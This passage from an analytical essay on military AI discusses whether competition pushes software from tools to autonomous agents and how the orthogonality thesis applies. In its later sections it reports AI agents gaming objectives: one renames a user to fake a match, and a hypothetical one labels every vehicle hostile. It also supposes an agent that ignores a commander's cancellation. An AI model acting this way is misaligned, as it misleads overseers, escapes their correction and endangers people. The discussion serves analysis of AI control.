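Others think the software's current form matters less than how competition is changing it. Suppose an army takes 20 minutes to find and hit a target, and people spend five of those minutes on approval. If software eliminates the other 15 minutes, the army becomes four times as fast. After that, it can get faster only by shortening the approval. An enemy that has the same software, but whose officers approve strikes in 20 seconds, will be 15 times as fast as that army.

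Gwern applies Amdahl's law to people who supervise machines. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading process, improving the program can't make the whole process more than twice as fast. Anyone competing on speed therefore has a reason to remove the person, even if the result is worse in other ways.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A detector can use only the picture it receives, while an agent can request another from a better angle or choose which examples to learn from. An agent can also do anything a tool can by answering questions and taking no other action, so with enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well. Gwern's example is chess, where strong players once improved on their programs' choices. From about 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games between teams of players and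 programs.

A tool might even recommend that it be turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, points out that a planning program is one of its owner's most useful resources, so the best plan may be to use the program as an agent. If an officer asks for the fastest way to hit ten launchers in an hour, the fastest way may be to let the planner direct the drones. In a 2014 book that Gwern discusses, Nick Bostrom expected dangerous plans of this sort to appear once a tool's search became good enough. He also warned that people can misuse a question-answering system that is itself safe, which is the more immediate worry in a war.

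*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It page accompanying a book on AI risk, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, so engineers can't keep them docile just by wanting to. It adds that AI companies are deliberately building agents because customers ask for them.

Drexler disagreed with much of this in 2019, arguing that AI develops as a growing set of services, such as translation or engineering design, and that agents are one type of product among many. Drexler wrote in a chapter heading that general-purpose agents "offer no compelling value". Customers have since decided otherwise, including the Pentagon, with its Agent Network. According to Davidovic, Anduril's Lattice, a command system that combines data from thousands of sensors, can already recommend sending a drone when its information is poor, and pass orders to connected drones and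 weapons.

Drexler's narrower claim that competition gives little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI has held up better. A government that will spend weeks deciding whether to widen a war gains little from saving five minutes, though five minutes matter a great deal when a missile is in the air.

Gwern's argument rests partly on the idea that a capable system has to learn as an agent. Language models count against this, because they learned most of what they know by predicting text, without acting on anything. But developers now need only add tools and a loop to turn such a model into an agent. Gwern noticed this early, and remarks that the danger of agents appearing inside tools had seemed mostly theoretical until OpenAI's GPT-3 turned out to imitate agents so well. Gwern's conclusion may therefore still hold even if the premise about learning is wrong.

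A better objection is that armies want other things besides speed. Fibre-optic drones, for example, avoid jamming while keeping a pilot in charge. The comparison with chess also favours machines, because a chess program always finds out who won, whereas a commander may never learn that the targeted truck was carrying drainpipes. Gwern accepts that regulation, the fear of rare disasters and the risk of someone hacking a whole fleet may slow the change.

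The shift to agents is therefore most likely where decisions must be made in seconds and mistakes show up quickly, as in shooting down missiles. The case for agents is weaker in choosing which people to attack, because mistakes there may stay hidden for years. Armies may still use them for that purpose. According to the officers, the Israeli army reduced human approval of such decisions to seconds while using a simple scoring model.

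### What this means for the orthogonality thesis

States pay large sums for military AI that serves lethal ends, so it is too optimistic to expect customers to want only helpful AI. The technical skill required doesn't prevent anyone from building these systems. At Google, some engineers refused the work or resigned, but others took it over. MacDermott and colleagues remark in passing that bad actors can already optimise a system to pursue harmful goals.

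The orthogonality thesis, however, concerns the final goals that an intelligent agent can have. Drexler states it as "any level of intelligence can be applied to any goal (more or less)", and there is a big difference between applying intelligence to a goal and having one. Military AI is excellent evidence that people can apply it to killing. Claude has served both a disease-control agency and a war, without anyone needing to build a model that valued either. But none of these cases shows a capable system that holds killing as a final goal. (Their absence doesn't refute the thesis either, since it is only about what is possible.)

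One reply is that a general agent with a combat mission comes much closer to having a combat goal. Davidovic imagines a commander telling a language-model agent to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". The agent would set itself sub-goals, such as watching the area, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions, and would reorder them when a new aircraft appeared on radar. Unlike the solver, it would keep working after producing a plan, and unlike the homing drone, it could weigh many objects and many ways of dealing with them. During that mission, it would have a combat goal in the full sense.

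The reply is that a goal assigned for one mission isn't a final goal. If the commander asks the same agent to find a missing relief truck, it will look for the truck. We can predict its behavior on both missions by assuming that it follows instructions, but only on the combat mission by assuming that it wants air superiority. MacDermott and colleagues similarly say that an observer can't fully appreciate how goal-directed such a system is without considering its instruction.

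Kenton and colleagues' method suggests a way to check whether destroying a target is an agent's goal in itself or only a means. Suppose an agent is ordered to protect a town and sets out to destroy a missile launcher. Its operators then tell it, truthfully, that the launcher has no missiles and will never get any more. If the agent turns to something else, it was trying to destroy the launcher only as a means. If it continues, either destroying the launcher is a goal in itself or the agent has misunderstood the order.

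Watching the agent may not be enough to identify its goal. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can affect its goal only through some intermediate outcome, it will look at least as goal-directed towards that outcome as towards the goal. An agent that can protect the town only by destroying launchers will therefore look at least as goal-directed towards destroying launchers as towards protecting the town.

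The rejoinder is right about the thesis. The distinction matters for control, although it makes no difference to a pilot in sector 7 that afternoon. An agent that follows instructions should stop when a commander cancels the order, provided the message arrives, but an agent with a final goal of killing would have a reason to ignore the cancellation. Developers who wanted an agent with that goal might try rewarding a general model for enemy deaths throughout its training. Nothing public suggests that anyone trained any of the six systems in the table that way.

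### Narrow software can still do great harm

Software can be unsafe even if it is too narrow to have goals of its own. Suppose an air-defence program has ten interceptors, and its developers told it to shoot down as many incoming objects as possible. Ten slow decoys and two armed drones are approaching. An interceptor has a 0.9 chance of hitting a decoy and a 0.6 chance of hitting an armed drone. The program would maximize its expected number of hits by firing one interceptor at each decoy, which would leave none for the armed drones.

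Firing at all ten decoys gives an expected nine hits. Moving two interceptors to the armed drones lowers that to 8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.6 = 8.4. So the program fires only at the decoys, and both armed drones get through. The program has made no error, since this choice maximizes expected hits. If its developers had set it to count only hits on armed drones, it would have fired five interceptors at each, and each drone would have had about a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of getting through.

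More general systems can go wrong in the same way, and they have more options for meeting the objective. Miehling and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated workplace that couldn't find a particular user, so it renamed another user to match. If an officer told an agent to leave no unidentified vehicles on the map by noon, it could comply by labelling them all hostile.

Narrowness protects against some dangers. The air-defence program can't acquire more interceptors or scheme to avoid being switched off, because it can only match interceptors to objects. But narrowness doesn't protect the people under the two armed drones. Better optimisation wouldn't protect them either, because a better program would only have found the plan to shoot at the decoys sooner.
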